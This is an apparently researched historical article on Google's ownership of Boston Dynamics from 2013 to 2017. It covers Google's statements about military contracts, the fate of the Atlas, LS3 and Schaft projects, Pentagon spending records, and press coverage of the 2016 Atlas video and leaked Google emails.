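# Google's ownership of Boston Dynamics, 2013–2017, and its distancing from military work

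## The 2013 purchase and what Google said about military contracts

Boston Dynamics is an engineering company in Waltham, Massachusetts, that builds legged robots. Google bought it in December 2013 and agreed in June 2017 to sell it to SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. For about ten years before Google bought it, the company had been funded largely by US military research money, above all from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Department's agency for funding new technology. Google had almost no military business. It said it would honour Boston Dynamics' existing contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor itself. People have interpreted that statement in very different ways, partly because it reached the public as a newspaper's paraphrase.

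### Boston Dynamics before Google

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where, according to MIT CBMM's *Marc Raibert* page, he was a professor until 1995. He had worked on machines that hop and run since about 1980, and DARPA funded that work too. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert*, he recalls taking the skeleton of a one-legged hopping robot to the agency's offices in a suitcase. A programme manager there liked it and later sent him $250,000.

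Boston Dynamics initially sold physics simulation and did not set out to make robots. It also built a surgical trainer that surgeons enjoyed but would not pay for. Work for Sony on a running version of Aibo, a small robot dog, brought Raibert's team back to legged robots. Raibert says the company "never had investors until Google bought us", so it needed clients who would pay for the research itself.

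BigDog, the robot that made the company famous, grew out of a 2002 DARPA request for proposals for robots modelled on animals. Raibert remembers 42 proposals, of which the agency funded three. One was for BigDog, a four-legged machine with a petrol engine, and the funding began in 2003, as he explained in Motion System Design's *Pet projects go robotic*. It was intended to carry loads for troops in country without roads.

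As a test, DARPA then required BigDog to carry the kind of equipment Marines carry over ground like a five-mile trail at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, which has holes and steep slopes. Scientific American's *Leggy "BigDog" Robot Set to Step Up for the Military* reports that the agency had spent $24 million on the robot by 2008 and that a demonstration was due that September. Raibert remembers the milestone as the trail itself, the Guadalcanal Trail, and says his engineers spent a lot of time hiking it with the robot. BigDog kept its balance and placed its own feet, but relied on a skilled operator walking with it to see the terrain. DARPA's *BigDog* page lists slopes of 35 degrees and loads of up to 150 kilograms among the things the robot managed in demonstrations.

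DARPA was paying for proof that something could be done, and a good result led to another research contract, in this case for the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), a bigger load carrier based on BigDog. Scientific American reported that DARPA and the Marine Corps agreed to pay $32 million for a prototype over 30 months. Boston Dynamics did not have to sell anything to the public. Raibert recalls interviewing a salesman who said that everyone knew the company and that it had no products at all, "Which was true", in Raibert's words. The Pentagon was its main customer, but Sony had also been a client, so the Foreign Policy Association's *Google Tentatively Enters the Military Industrial Complex* went a little too far in stating that the firm had never contracted commercially.

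Boston Dynamics had received nearly $140 million in Defense Department contracts since 2000, a large sum for a company of about 80 people. Southern's *Google Acquires Military Robot-Maker Boston Dynamics* took the total from USASpending.gov, the federal government's public spending record. One contract, worth $10.8 million, was still running in December 2013. Under it, Boston Dynamics built and maintained Atlas, a humanoid robot, for teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that held its trials that month.

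For *Under Google, robot maker reduces dependence on military funding* (CIO New Zealand, 2014), Martyn Williams checked federal procurement records and found that Boston Dynamics received $27.8 million in military funding in 2011, $33.2 million in 2012 and $31.2 million in 2013, or about $92 million in total. If the two counts are comparable, roughly two thirds of the company's military funding since 2000 came in those three years, just before Google bought it. Google's own income from defence work since 2000 was $300,000, according to an article from the London *Independent* that the NZ Herald reprinted.

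### Rubin's robotics companies

Andy Rubin, who had run Google's Android phone software until March 2013, led the buying. By early December he had acquired seven robotics companies. Keay (2013), in *Google buys up robotics companies from DRC*, listed them:

- Schaft, a Tokyo maker of humanoid robots and an entrant in the Robotics Challenge
- Industrial Perception, which worked on machine vision and on arms for loading and unloading trucks
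- Meka and Redwood Robotics, makers of robot arms
- Holomni, a maker of high-tech wheels
- Bot & Dolly and Autofuss, sister companies in robot-held cameras and advertising, with effects for the film *Gravity* to their credit

Boston Dynamics was the eighth robotics company Google bought in about half a year. McCallion notes in *Google acquires veteran robotics firm Boston Dynamics* that the other seven, unlike Boston Dynamics, were start-ups.

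Rubin's first targets were manufacturing, especially of consumer electronics, and logistics. He asked for patience, saying, "We need enough runway and a 10-year vision" (quoted by McEntegart in *Android's Andy Rubin Now Working On Google's Robotics*). He left Google in October 2014, less than a year later. None of the plans he described had a military use. It was also hard to see how a walking machine would help in an electronics factory, a point Silicon UK's *Google Acquires Robot Leader Boston Dynamics* made at the time about humanoid robots in general.

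Keay, who runs the trade group Silicon Valley Robotics, guessed that Google meant to build on the results of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, as it had done with an earlier DARPA contest for its self-driving car project. If she was right, Google wanted the engineering that Pentagon money had produced and had little use for more of the money. Keay was inferring this from outside the company, but her guess fits what Google then said about military contracts.

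Google completed the purchase on Friday 13 December 2013, according to *Google Buys Boston Dynamics, Gets a Bunch of Scary Robots* (Chang, 2013), and *The New York Times* broke the news the next day. Google did not disclose the price, and the two figures that have circulated since are guesses. In *Google puts Boston Dynamics up for sale*, Tobe (2016) reported that "various sources" had estimated $60 million plus extensive stock options, and that the *Dallas Business Journal* had more recently estimated $500 million, which Tobe called a "guesstimate". Without the options, the lower figure is less than two years of the company's military income at the 2013 rate, while the higher is sixteen years of it. The estimates are too far apart to be much use as evidence of what Google thought it was buying.

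### What Google promised

Google executives said that the company "would honor existing military contracts" but "did not plan to move toward becoming a military contractor on its own". This promise comes from one sentence in the *Times* report of 14 December, which *Google Extends Its Robotics Reach With Boston Dynamics Buyout* (Weiss, 2013) reproduced two days later.

These are a reporter's words for what unnamed executives told him. A Google spokesperson confirmed the purchase to Weiss but declined to say more. Oreskovic (2013), reporting for Reuters, got no comment from Google and relied on "a person familiar with the matter" to confirm that Google would honour the contracts. Oreskovic does not report that person saying anything about Google's future as a contractor. Other outlets also made small changes to the sentence when they repeated it. BuzzFeed News' *Google Joins The Military-Industrial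 Complex* said that Google did not "currently" plan to become a contractor, a qualifier missing from the sentence as Weiss quotes it.

People have taken the promise to mean that Google would finish the current work, that it would seek no new military work, or that it would never let the military use the robots. The reported words support some of these readings much more strongly than others.

Google said it would finish Boston Dynamics' current military contracts. Kotaku Australia's *Google Buys Company Famous For Scary Military Robots* noted the awkward result that Google would be in the military contracting business until those contracts ended.

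The sentence is ambiguous about new work. "On its own" could mean Google as distinct from Boston Dynamics, which would leave the subsidiary free to bid for the next DARPA programme, or it could cover any work beyond the contracts Google had inherited. "Did not plan" describes an intention in December 2013, with no stated duration. Most reporters took the broader meaning. Silicon UK wrote that Google would not launch new projects linked to the armed forces, and the Foreign Policy Association wrote that executives had no intention of further military contracting.

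In early 2014, Google confirmed that it was not pursuing new military contracts, as reported in Popular Science's *Google Rumored to be Pulling its Team From the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. This statement supports the reading better than the original sentence does, since it came from the company itself and leaves less room for Boston Dynamics to keep bidding. However, a company can stop seeking work without promising to refuse it. In March 2015, *The Wall Street Journal* went further, citing one unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking. It reported that Google's robotics team had no interest in military applications or Pentagon funding, as quoted in Roll Call's *Google Snubs Pentagon Robotics Contest* (2015).

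Nothing in Google's reported words suggests that it would keep the robots away from the military, and honouring the contracts meant continuing to supply them. Marines were trying out LS3, a robot designed to carry their loads, in Hawaii in July 2014, seven months after Google became its owner. Google also kept its commitment to supply Atlas robots for DARPA's own contest. The Atlantic Council's 2014 commentary *How is DARPA supposed to build its Cylons* therefore overstated the case when it described Google as "swearing off any further cooperation" with the Defense Department in robotics, and all the companies it had bought as "inaccessible by the military". Google's plan not to be a military contractor also did not limit what a later owner of Boston Dynamics might sell, or to whom.

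Some accounts of the episode describe Google as "letting the contracts lapse", a paraphrase whose origin is unclear. The idea dates back to the first reports of the purchase. Kotaku Australia wrote that Google had no business staying in the field once the obligations were done. PhoneArena's *Google buys Boston Dynamics* likewise said that Google would deliver the Atlas robots but did not plan to remain a Pentagon supplier. Both cited the *Times*, and both made the absence of a plan sound more like a planned exit. "Lapse" adds to the confusion because it suggests that Google would drop the work. Honouring the contracts meant doing the work, and only their renewal was undecided.

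### The reaction in December 2013

Much of the press reaction consisted of jokes about Google's motto, "Don't be evil", or about Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The *Independent*'s joke was "Google search and destroy". The purchase also came at a bad time for Google, whose name kept appearing in the disclosures about surveillance by the National Security Agency.

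Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert at the University of Sheffield, hoped Google would build a civilian robot to deliver parcels or help in the home, but feared that "the multimillion-dollar lure of military contracts" would draw it away from civilian work. The NZ Herald added that a robot like BigDog might end up carrying weapons even if its maker never produced any.

Brian Gerkey, whose Open Source Robotics Foundation wrote simulation software for the Robotics Challenge, rejected this worry on economic grounds. He told Popular Science a few weeks later that the military market was too small to interest Google. The military needs a limited number of robots, he argued, and even the firms that sold to it were looking for other buyers. The magazine cited iRobot, which had delivered some 5,000 robots to the US armed forces, more than any other company, but had also sold about 8 million Roomba vacuum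 cleaners. Household robots brought in 82 per cent of its revenue in 2012. Gerkey's argument is a good one and doesn't depend on Google's ethics, but it assumes that Google would find a civilian product for legged robots that it could sell in volume, and no such product existed in 2013.

According to the NZ Herald piece, Raibert insisted that Boston Dynamics did not exist to be a military contractor and that its aim was to advance robotics. This is believable as an account of his motive, since he had started with a robot pogo stick and, by his own account, no thought of a practical use for it. But it leaves out nearly everything about who funded the company, which Raibert has also discussed frankly. Years later, he said DARPA funding was something "which we got a lot of, got very good at getting".

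## What happened to the military projects under Google

Google inherited two large Pentagon projects when it bought Boston Dynamics. One was to supply and maintain Atlas robots for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and the other was to build a tougher and quieter LS3. Google also owned Schaft, which was about to compete in the Challenge. Boston Dynamics kept working on Atlas until the Challenge ended, while Schaft gave up DARPA's money in March 2014 and had left the contest by June. The Marine Corps, rather than Google, ended the LS3 project.

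### Atlas and the Robotics Challenge

DARPA set up the contest after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Gill Pratt, the programme manager who ran it, wanted robots that could go where people could not safely work. Pratt (2014), in *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, cited a study of the accident's first 24 hours, which found moments when a small difference would have kept it from getting out of control. Entrants could join on one of four tracks:

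- Track A teams built their own robot and software. DARPA gave seven of them about $1.8 million each, and later gave six teams about $1.2 million more.
- Track B teams wrote software only. There were eleven, with up to $375,000 each.
- Track C teams also wrote software only, but without funding. There were 115.
- Track D teams built their own robot and paid for it themselves.

Boston Dynamics' part was to supply the robot on which software teams would run their programs. The official notice of its $10.8 million contract, reproduced in SAM Daily (2012), is dated 10 August 2012. According to AFCEA's *Boston Dynamics to Build Humanoid Robots for DARPA*, the company was to build a set of identical humanoids for both phases of the contest, and DARPA would cover its costs and pay a fixed fee on top. The best teams in a simulated round in June 2013 won the use of an Atlas and some funding, and DARPA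 (2013) promised them continuing technical support from Boston Dynamics. Google therefore took on a commitment that ran through to the finals. In March 2014 The Verge called this "a shotgun marriage" that would last at least another year (quoted in Payne, 2014, *Google & DARPA want divorce*).

The physical trials took place in Florida on 20 and 21 December 2013, a week after Google completed the purchase. Sixteen teams attempted eight tasks, such as climbing a ladder and closing valves. DARPA (2014) lists Schaft first with 27 points out of 32. IHMC Robotics, a team from a Florida research institute, came second with 20 points, using an Atlas.

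DARPA paid Boston Dynamics $1.1 million in April 2014 for its part in the contest. CIO New Zealand found no other federal payment to the company that year up to July. DARPA's *Upgraded Atlas Robot to Go Wireless as the Stakes Are Raised* (2015) describes a version of the Atlas robot that was 75 per cent new, keeping only the lower legs and feet. The first Atlas needed a power cable. The new one had a 3.7-kilowatt-hour battery, good for up to an hour of mixed work, and a pump that could run at lower pressure to save energy. It also had stronger electric forearms, an extra wrist joint that let it turn a door handle without moving the whole arm, and three onboard computers. Seven teams saw it in Waltham in the week of 12 January 2015 and were due to receive their robots by the end of the month.

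DARPA did not publish a price for the upgrade. Its funding list for the 2015 fiscal year, which began in October 2014, has three entries under the Robotics Challenge, worth about $2.4 million together. Two are for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, one is for Chugach World Services, and none is for Boston Dynamics. DARPA may have committed the money earlier, perhaps including the April payment, or Google may have paid some of the cost. The first seems more likely because the 2012 contract already covered robots for both phases, but no published figure confirms it.

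At the finals in California in June 2015, IHMC's Atlas scored eight points, the same as the winner, and lost only because it took about six minutes longer. The team won $1 million. MIT's team came sixth overall and second among the teams using Atlas. A year and a half after Google bought Boston Dynamics, the company's robots were among the best performers in a Pentagon contest. The work ended because the contest was over, and DARPA had never planned to continue it beyond the finals.

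### Schaft's withdrawal

Schaft had no robots to supply to other teams. DARPA offered each of the top eight teams in the trials up to $1 million to prepare for the finals, so if Schaft had stayed on Track A, it would have taken new Pentagon money while Google owned it.

In January 2014 a participant in the DARPA Robotics Challenge told Popular Science that Google was pulling Schaft out because it did not want more military funding. The participant had no inside knowledge of Google's decision, and Google dismissed the story as "rumor and speculation". The story was partly right, since Schaft gave up DARPA's funding but stayed in the contest. On 21 March, DARPA's *Field of Competitors Expands for DRC Finals* (2014) announced that Schaft would move to Track D, which was for self-funded teams. IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals* put the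 funding it declined at $1 million.

DARPA used the money to bring in more teams, and the three that had tied for ninth place became finalists. Two of them, THOR and ViGIR, became eligible for up to $500,000 each. The third, Team KAIST from South Korea, continued to fund itself and later won the finals and the $2 million prize.

Schaft never reached the finals. On 26 June 2014 DARPA (2014) announced that the company had chosen to withdraw "to focus on the development of its first commercial product". *The Wall Street Journal*, however, in a passage quoted by Roll Call, wrote that Google withdrew it. As Schaft's owner, Google must at least have agreed.

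CBS News' *Google turns down military money for robot competition* suggested that Schaft's switch to self-funding let Google avoid "politically touchy entanglements". The Register's *Google pulls SCHAFT out of military honeypot, sprays gold at bot team* described the switch as mostly a courtesy from a company that could easily afford it. When Schaft left in June, Pratt said it no longer needed the funding and wanted to concentrate on a commercial product, according to Engadget's *DARPA's top robotics challenge contender to become a commercial Google robot* (2014).

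In April, Boston Dynamics accepted $1.1 million from DARPA, about two weeks after Schaft had turned down a similar sum from the same agency for the same contest. Google needed neither sum, so its wealth by itself explains little about Schaft's refusal. The difference is that Boston Dynamics was already under contract, while Schaft's money would have been new. Google had made the same distinction in December 2013, when it said it would honour existing contracts. Google therefore probably wanted to avoid new military business, although nobody at Google or Schaft gave this as the reason on the record.

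However, Schaft still had ties to the Pentagon after switching to Track D. According to The Register, self-funded entrants still had to license their technology to DARPA on fair and reasonable terms. The Pentagon would also have paid the prize if a self-funded team had won. If Google had only wanted to keep its distance from the military, Schaft could have left the competition in March.

The product explanation fits the June withdrawal better. DARPA had just set the finals for a year later and made them much harder. Robots would have to work without cables, get up by themselves after a fall and finish in about one hour instead of the four allowed in the trials. Preparing would have taken much of a small company's time. But Schaft still had not brought a product to market by the time Google agreed to sell it three years later, so the explanation is evidence only of what the company intended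 in 2014.

### LS3 and Spot with the Marines

In September 2013, three months before Google bought Boston Dynamics, DARPA added $9,983,844 (Vision Systems Design, *DARPA invests in vision-guided robots*, 2013) to the $32 million LS3 contract from 2010. The money was for an enhanced version, due by 31 March 2015, that would be more reliable and easier to use, according to Washington Technology's *Boston Dynamics wins $10M contract to develop new walking robot* (2013). It would also withstand small-arms fire better and have a quiet power supply, so DARPA evidently knew that noise was a problem before Google was involved with the robot.

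Boston Dynamics' military work continued under Google. In July 2014, the Marines tested its LS3 robot in Hawaii during a multinational exercise with some 25,000 personnel. The robot, which they nicknamed Cujo, followed a team of five using computer vision and carried up to 400 pounds. Smithsonian Magazine's *Boston Dynamics' Robotic Mule Is Doing War Games With the Marines* (2014) called the exercise the robot's first test in a military setting. Brandon Dieckmann, one of the infantrymen working with it, looked forward to seeing a later version "15-20 years down the line", which suggests that even the people who liked it did not think it was nearly ready.

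In September 2015 Marines at Quantico also tried Spot, the smaller electric robot that Boston Dynamics had developed under Google. Spot solved the noise problem, but it could carry only about 40 pounds, a tenth of LS3's load. The Marines were more interested in it as a scout, but it could not yet scout without a human operator.

The Marine Corps put both robots into storage at the end of 2015. Its main objection to LS3 was that the petrol engine, which sounded like a lawnmower, would give away the troops' position. The Marines had also struggled to work out how to repair the robot in the field and fit it into an ordinary patrol. These objections were practical and did not concern Google's attitude to military work.

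Google's attitude could still have affected what happened next. A company that depended on the Pentagon would have had a strong reason to propose another version, as Boston Dynamics had done when BigDog led to LS3, but Google had no such reason. Still, the Marines themselves chose not to continue with LS3, and Google did not take a nearly finished product away from them.

The Spot trial is harder to reconcile with the idea that Google kept its robots away from the military. Spot was a new robot, first shown more than a year after the purchase, and Marines were testing it within months. It is unclear which contract, if any, paid for the trial. In February 2015, Fortune's *5 things you need to know about the coolest company Google owns* noted that Boston Dynamics' website still listed DARPA, the Navy, the Army and the Marines as partners.

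### Federal spending after the purchase

The spending records show how far the company's military income fell. Government Contracts Won's *Boston Dynamics, Inc* gives these yearly totals for Defense Department contracts:

| Year | Entries | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 12 | $34,198,064 |
| 2013 | 11 | $31,193,005 |
| 2014 | 9 | −$3,759,834 |
| 2015 | 6 | $1,724,912 |
| 2016 | 3 | −$1,094 |
| 2017 | 2 | −$79,796 |

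In a year with a negative total, the Pentagon took back more previously committed money than it added. The net total for 2014 to 2017 was about minus $2.1 million. DARPA paid $1.1 million in April 2014, so the reductions that year must have come to at least $4.9 million, assuming both counts cover the same period. The totals do not show which contracts the Pentagon reduced.

The totals also do not show whether Boston Dynamics won any new military contract under Google, because each combines new awards with changes to old ones. The $1.7 million in 2015 could be a small new contract or the last additions to Atlas and LS3. DARPA's list for fiscal 2015 has no line for LS3 under its name or initials, but the money could have come under another heading or from another part of the Pentagon. A trade report in March 2016 still listed DARPA as a customer, but that could reflect past work. A small new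 contract is possible, but a large one is very unlikely because it would stand out in the totals unless an equally large reduction offset it.

Google's refusal to seek new military work may have started the fall in Boston Dynamics' Pentagon income and probably explains much of it, but it can't be the only reason the income stayed so low. The company had always depended on a few big programmes, and its Pentagon total had dropped before, from $8.2 million in 2008 to $3 million in 2009. Atlas and LS3 were both due to finish in 2015 in any case. Its Pentagon income did not recover after Google agreed to sell the company. The net totals for 2018 and 2019 are negative, and the one for 2020 is $94,200.

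### The worry in defence circles

Some people in the defence world thought the Pentagon was losing an important supplier. James Hasik, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, considered several motives for Google's behaviour in the spring of 2014. He doubted that Google was building its own robot army, and he was not satisfied with the idea that it was acting on conscience after the disclosures about government surveillance. He suspected that Google wanted to do robotics on a large scale and "has the money to do what it wants, without asking Uncle Sam". He worried that the military would lose both the technology and the design teams.

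Hasik got some of the facts wrong. He wrote that Schaft and Boston Dynamics had come first and second in the trials and that both had since left the contest. Boston Dynamics had not entered a team. IHMC came second using a Boston Dynamics robot, and the company went on supplying Atlas for another year. Schaft was still in the contest when DARPA made its March announcement.

William Lynn, a former deputy secretary of defence and former lobbyist for the arms maker Raytheon, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Google's purchase of Boston Dynamics was a sign that the Pentagon could lose its edge in autonomous robots, according to io9's *The Innovation Economy Is Killing The Military-Industrial Complex*. Lynn said the Pentagon had once exported technology to the commercial world but was now a net importer. Five of the largest US defence contractors together spent about $4 billion on research and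 development, less than half of what Microsoft or Toyota spent alone. He wanted the Pentagon to attract companies like Google by loosening its rules on intellectual property, simplifying its audits and shortening its development cycles.

Lynn's remedies fit this case poorly. Boston Dynamics had done well under the Pentagon's existing rules before its owner changed in 2013, and none of Google's reported statements about its reluctance concerned audits or patents. Brian Gerkey's argument that the military market was too small to interest Google would also still apply if the Pentagon reformed its paperwork.

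The projects suffered less than Hasik feared. DARPA lost the best team from its trials, but it used the money to support others and had 23 teams at the finals. DARPA also got its upgraded Atlas robots. The Marines tested LS3 and Spot and decided they did not want them yet. Hasik's worry is more justified for the work that might have come next. By 2016 the Pentagon had almost no contract business with the company whose research it had funded for more than a decade, and the engineers were following Google's priorities.

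### Google's later policy on weapons

Google first published a general rule on weapons in June 2018, a year after it agreed to sell Boston Dynamics. Employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google had decided not to renew its Maven contract. Its new AI principles ruled out designing AI for weapons but allowed other work with the military. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion in total. Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its own staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

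## The 2016 Atlas video and the leaked emails

By early 2016, the DARPA Robotics Challenge was over and the Marines had put LS3 and Spot into storage, but Boston Dynamics was still developing Atlas. Vision Systems Design's *Boston Dynamics introduces next generation Atlas humanoid robot* (2016) dates the video of the new version to 23 February. The video had more than 15 million views by mid-March, when news came out that Google wanted to sell the company. Leaked emails about the video from a Google spokeswoman are the best evidence that Google worried about the robots' public image, but reporters often read more into them than she had written.

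### What the video shows

The new Atlas was 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighed 180 pounds, according to Ackerman (2016). That was about half the weight of the 345-pound robot that teams had used in the Challenge.

According to BGR's *Google Robot Opens Doors, Picks Itself Up After Getting Knocked Over*, the video begins with Atlas opening the front door of Boston Dynamics' headquarters and walking out. The robot then crosses uneven ground in a snowy wood without a cable and keeps its balance. Back indoors, in a warehouse setting, it picks up two 10-pound boxes and puts them on shelves.

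A man with a hockey stick then knocks a box out of Atlas's arms and shoves the robot backwards. Atlas stumbles, recovers and goes after the box again, as IFLScience recounts. Next, the man pushes it from behind with a long tube, and it falls on its front. The tube was cardboard, according to The Star's *Atlas robot knocked down, gets up again* (2016). In the last shots, Atlas pushes itself up onto its knees, stands and walks out of the door. Vision Systems Design later wrote that the employee had knocked Atlas down with the hockey stick, conflating two scenes.

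Ackerman saw signs that the robot was less autonomous than it appeared. Outdoors, the spinning laser sensor in its head seemed still much of the time, so a person was probably steering. Some of the box lifting looked autonomous, but he could not tell how much. The robot also fell onto several layers of mats. He was still very impressed, and thought the robot was far ahead of almost any other humanoid at surviving a fall and getting up again.

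### Why Boston Dynamics pushed its robots on camera

Marc Raibert gave his reasons in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He built his first hopping machine that could move in three dimensions in the early 1980s, and learned from it that a video of a robot simply hopping is "a so what". He said that if viewers also see the robot fall a couple of times, they notice how easily it falls and appreciate what it is doing when it stays up.

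The pushing also tested the robot. Raibert wanted robots that would not fail at the first event their programmers had not expected, and interfering with a robot on camera shows how much it can handle. In other videos, engineers pushed on a door that Spot was trying to open and used a rope to pull a robot back down the stairs it was climbing.

Raibert made the final edit of most of the company's videos until about 2020, and his rule was "no explanation". He thought that if the robot was doing something worth showing, titles would only get in the way. This made for good videos, but they left out a lot. In one, Atlas climbs three big steps, which took 109 attempts over about six weeks. Raibert says this wasn't cheating, because once the robot could do it, it succeeded a high percentage of the time. He may well be right, but the finished video doesn't show the success rate.

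Some viewers criticised the BigDog videos because a person was driving the robot, and Raibert says he now understands the complaint. His team was showing that the machine could climb a hill on legs, while the critics were thinking about autonomy. The same argument came up in October 2018, when Axios' *Boston Dynamics’ inscrutable robots* quoted Hal Hodson, a technology reporter at *The Economist*, who doubted that Atlas could find its way out of a random hotel room. He thought the public came away believing that robots could already do the tasks in the videos, and he didn't think people were stupid for believing it. He suggested that the company say how many runs each video had taken and show what the robot perceived.

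The lack of explanation probably made the 2016 video more frightening. Viewers who knew about the mats, and that a person was probably driving the robot, would have had less reason to think it had a will of its own. Without that information, people drew on films to interpret what they saw. Hsu reported in *Google Steps Away from Humanoid Robot PR Problem* that many YouTube comments called the robot "terrifying" or mentioned the *Terminator* films.

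Many other commenters felt sorry for Atlas. Boston Dynamics had filmed the pushing to show off the robot's balance, but these viewers saw humans bullying a robot that was trying to do its job. At least two parody videos were sympathetic to Atlas. One portrayed it as a lover of boxes, and in the other it swore at its overseers.

### How the emails reached the press

The leaked documents were minutes of a November 2015 meeting of Google's robotics group, known internally as Replicant, at which managers discussed products and money, and later emails, including some that Courtney Hohne wrote after the video came out in February 2016. Hohne was a director of communications at Google and the spokeswoman for Google X, its laboratory for long-range projects.

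According to Bloomberg News, someone mistakenly posted the minutes and several of the later emails on an online forum that other Google staff could read, and an employee who saw them there passed them to Bloomberg. Bloomberg reported on them on Thursday 17 March 2016, along with the news that Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, had decided to sell Boston Dynamics. Vanian (2016) confirms the date in *Google Reportedly Selling This High-Profile Robotics Company*. Bolton (2016), in *Google reportedly selling robotics company Boston Dynamics*, was among the journalists who repeated both stories that day.

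Publishing the two stories together had a lasting effect on how people understood the emails. Bloomberg's readers learned at the same time that Google was selling Boston Dynamics and that Google's press office found the video awkward, so they could easily assume that this discomfort had led to the sale.

### What Hohne wrote

Hohne told colleagues that the technology press was excited about the video. But her team had begun to notice "negative threads about it being terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". She asked them to "distance X from this video". She explained that Google would not comment on the video because it had little to add and "we don't want to answer most of the Qs it triggers".

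One of those questions was about Boston Dynamics' place in Google, and Hohne did not want to start "a whole separate media cycle" about it. She had good reason to expect one, because Boston Dynamics had not moved into Google X with the rest of Replicant in December 2015, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google looks to sell robot-maker Boston Dynamics* noted.

The X spokeswoman therefore had an organisational reason, as well as a public-relations one, for asking to distance X from the video. X was not in charge of Boston Dynamics, and she did not want to answer for the robot. Reporters found this confusing. Almost a year later, Hackett (2017), in *Leaked Video Reveals ‘Nightmare Inducing’ Google Robot*, still described X as the company's owner.

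Hohne was writing to colleagues and had no need to reassure the public, so the emails are good evidence of what she thought, though weaker evidence of what Google as a whole thought. Part of a spokeswoman's job is to notice negative comments early and decide whether answering them would make things worse. Her advice to keep quiet is what one would expect from a cautious press team, whatever Alphabet's executives thought of the robot.

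### How reporters stretched the emails

Vanian wrote that Alphabet executives reportedly feared for the company's image, and cited the spokesperson's email as support. Demaitre (2016), in *Google, Boston Dynamics Part Ways*, suggested that Google wanted to avoid a backlash against "killer robots" or job losses. Hohne did mention jobs, but Demaitre added "killer robots". The text of HotHardware's *Google Parent Alphabet Looks To Sell Underperforming And Skynet Press Liability* was closer to the emails than its headline was. It said the press team mainly feared that Alphabet would be associated with a push into humanoid robots. If that was the fear, it has since passed, as Boston Dynamics (2026) has announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to put DeepMind's models on new Atlas robots.

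Others treated the video as a reason for the sale. The Christian Science Monitor suggested that the videos' success may have "doomed" Boston Dynamics. The Drive's *Google Is Scared of Boston Dynamics’ Terrifying Robots, Too* joked that Google was so scared that it was trying to sell the company, but also reported that Google had wanted to sell before the video came out.

The timing is strong evidence that the video did not cause the decision to sell. Managers were complaining about money in November, and Boston Dynamics was left out of X in December, two months before the video was released. Hsu, relying on Bloomberg's sources, also concluded that the decision had more to do with the lack of a product than with the video. Bad publicity could still have made executives keener to sell, but Hohne did not mention a sale in the passages Bloomberg quoted.

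### Fear of weapons and fear for jobs

The worries of 2016 differed from those of December 2013, when Noel Sharkey feared the lure of military contracts and the NZ Herald feared robots carrying weapons. Those earlier fears were about the company's customers and what they might do with the machines.

In the quoted emails, Hohne wrote about a robot that looked terrifying and might take people's jobs, but she did not mention weapons, the Pentagon or Boston Dynamics' old contracts. The emails are therefore poor evidence that Google was distancing itself from military work in 2016. Google had stopped seeking that work two years earlier, and the large projects it inherited had ended.

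"Terrifying" is a vague word, which leaves some room for doubt. People were making *Terminator* jokes in both years, and BuzzFeed News had called Atlas "Terminator-esque" in 2013, when it was a disaster-response robot. Some of the threads Hohne had seen may have been about robot soldiers, and a reporter calling about the video might well have asked about the Pentagon. Vanian, in the article on the sale, described the company's humanoid robots as designed for military purposes. But the idea that Hohne wanted to avoid questions about the military is a guess.

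Even in 2013, the *Terminator* comparison was mostly a joke. The NZ Herald article called it overblown. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, chuckled when Chang (2013) asked him about it in *Google Paves the Way to a Robotic Future*. Nourbakhsh said robots were not going to kill their owners, and he took the purchase as a sign that Google wanted to bring robots out of the factory.

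The fear for jobs was harder to dismiss. The video showed a humanoid stacking boxes, a job people are paid to do, and Andy Rubin's first targets for Google's robots had been manufacturing and logistics. Google could get rid of a frightening humanoid by selling Boston Dynamics, but a successful robot in either field would have raised the same fear for jobs. Hsu pointed out that Google would also still have to make the public comfortable with its self-driving cars.

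### A less intimidating robot

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive, also worried about how people would react to the robots, but he treated it as a design problem. Raibert recalls Page asking him in a meeting whether he could make a smaller robot, about 60 pounds, that "wouldn't be so intimidating" in a house. Raibert said yes, and his engineers started working on it.

Raibert says this request inspired Spot "pretty much as it exists today". The wording matters because Boston Dynamics had already built a battery-powered robot with hydraulic legs. The prototype that followed Page's request was the company's first with no hydraulics. The Spot that Marines tried at Quantico in 2015 was probably the earlier kind, so the request does not show that Page had that robot built to suit the public instead of the military. Raibert does not date the meeting, so it could have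 come before or after the Atlas video.

Page's question shows that he had household customers in mind. BigDog's size was useful to a Marine with a heavy load but a drawback in a living room. Page was asking for something close to the civilian robot that Sharkey had hoped for in 2013.

Raibert was relaxed about the robots' reputation. On 31 January 2017, while Alphabet still owned the company, he showed an audience of entrepreneurs and investors in Beverly Hills a video of Handle, a robot with wheels on the ends of its legs. He introduced it by saying he thought it would be "a nightmare inducing robot". Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist in the audience, filmed the presentation on his phone and put it on YouTube. He then blurred the part with the robot, and later removed the blur. He wrote on Facebook, "Now the scary robots have wheels, and can jump around!"

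Hackett reported that Raibert was joking at his own company's expense, though headlines about the "leaked" footage made his phrase sound like a serious judgment of the robot. The joke is not evidence that anyone at Google was alarmed. If anything, it suggests that Raibert did not share Hohne's wish to keep the subject of scary robots out of the news.

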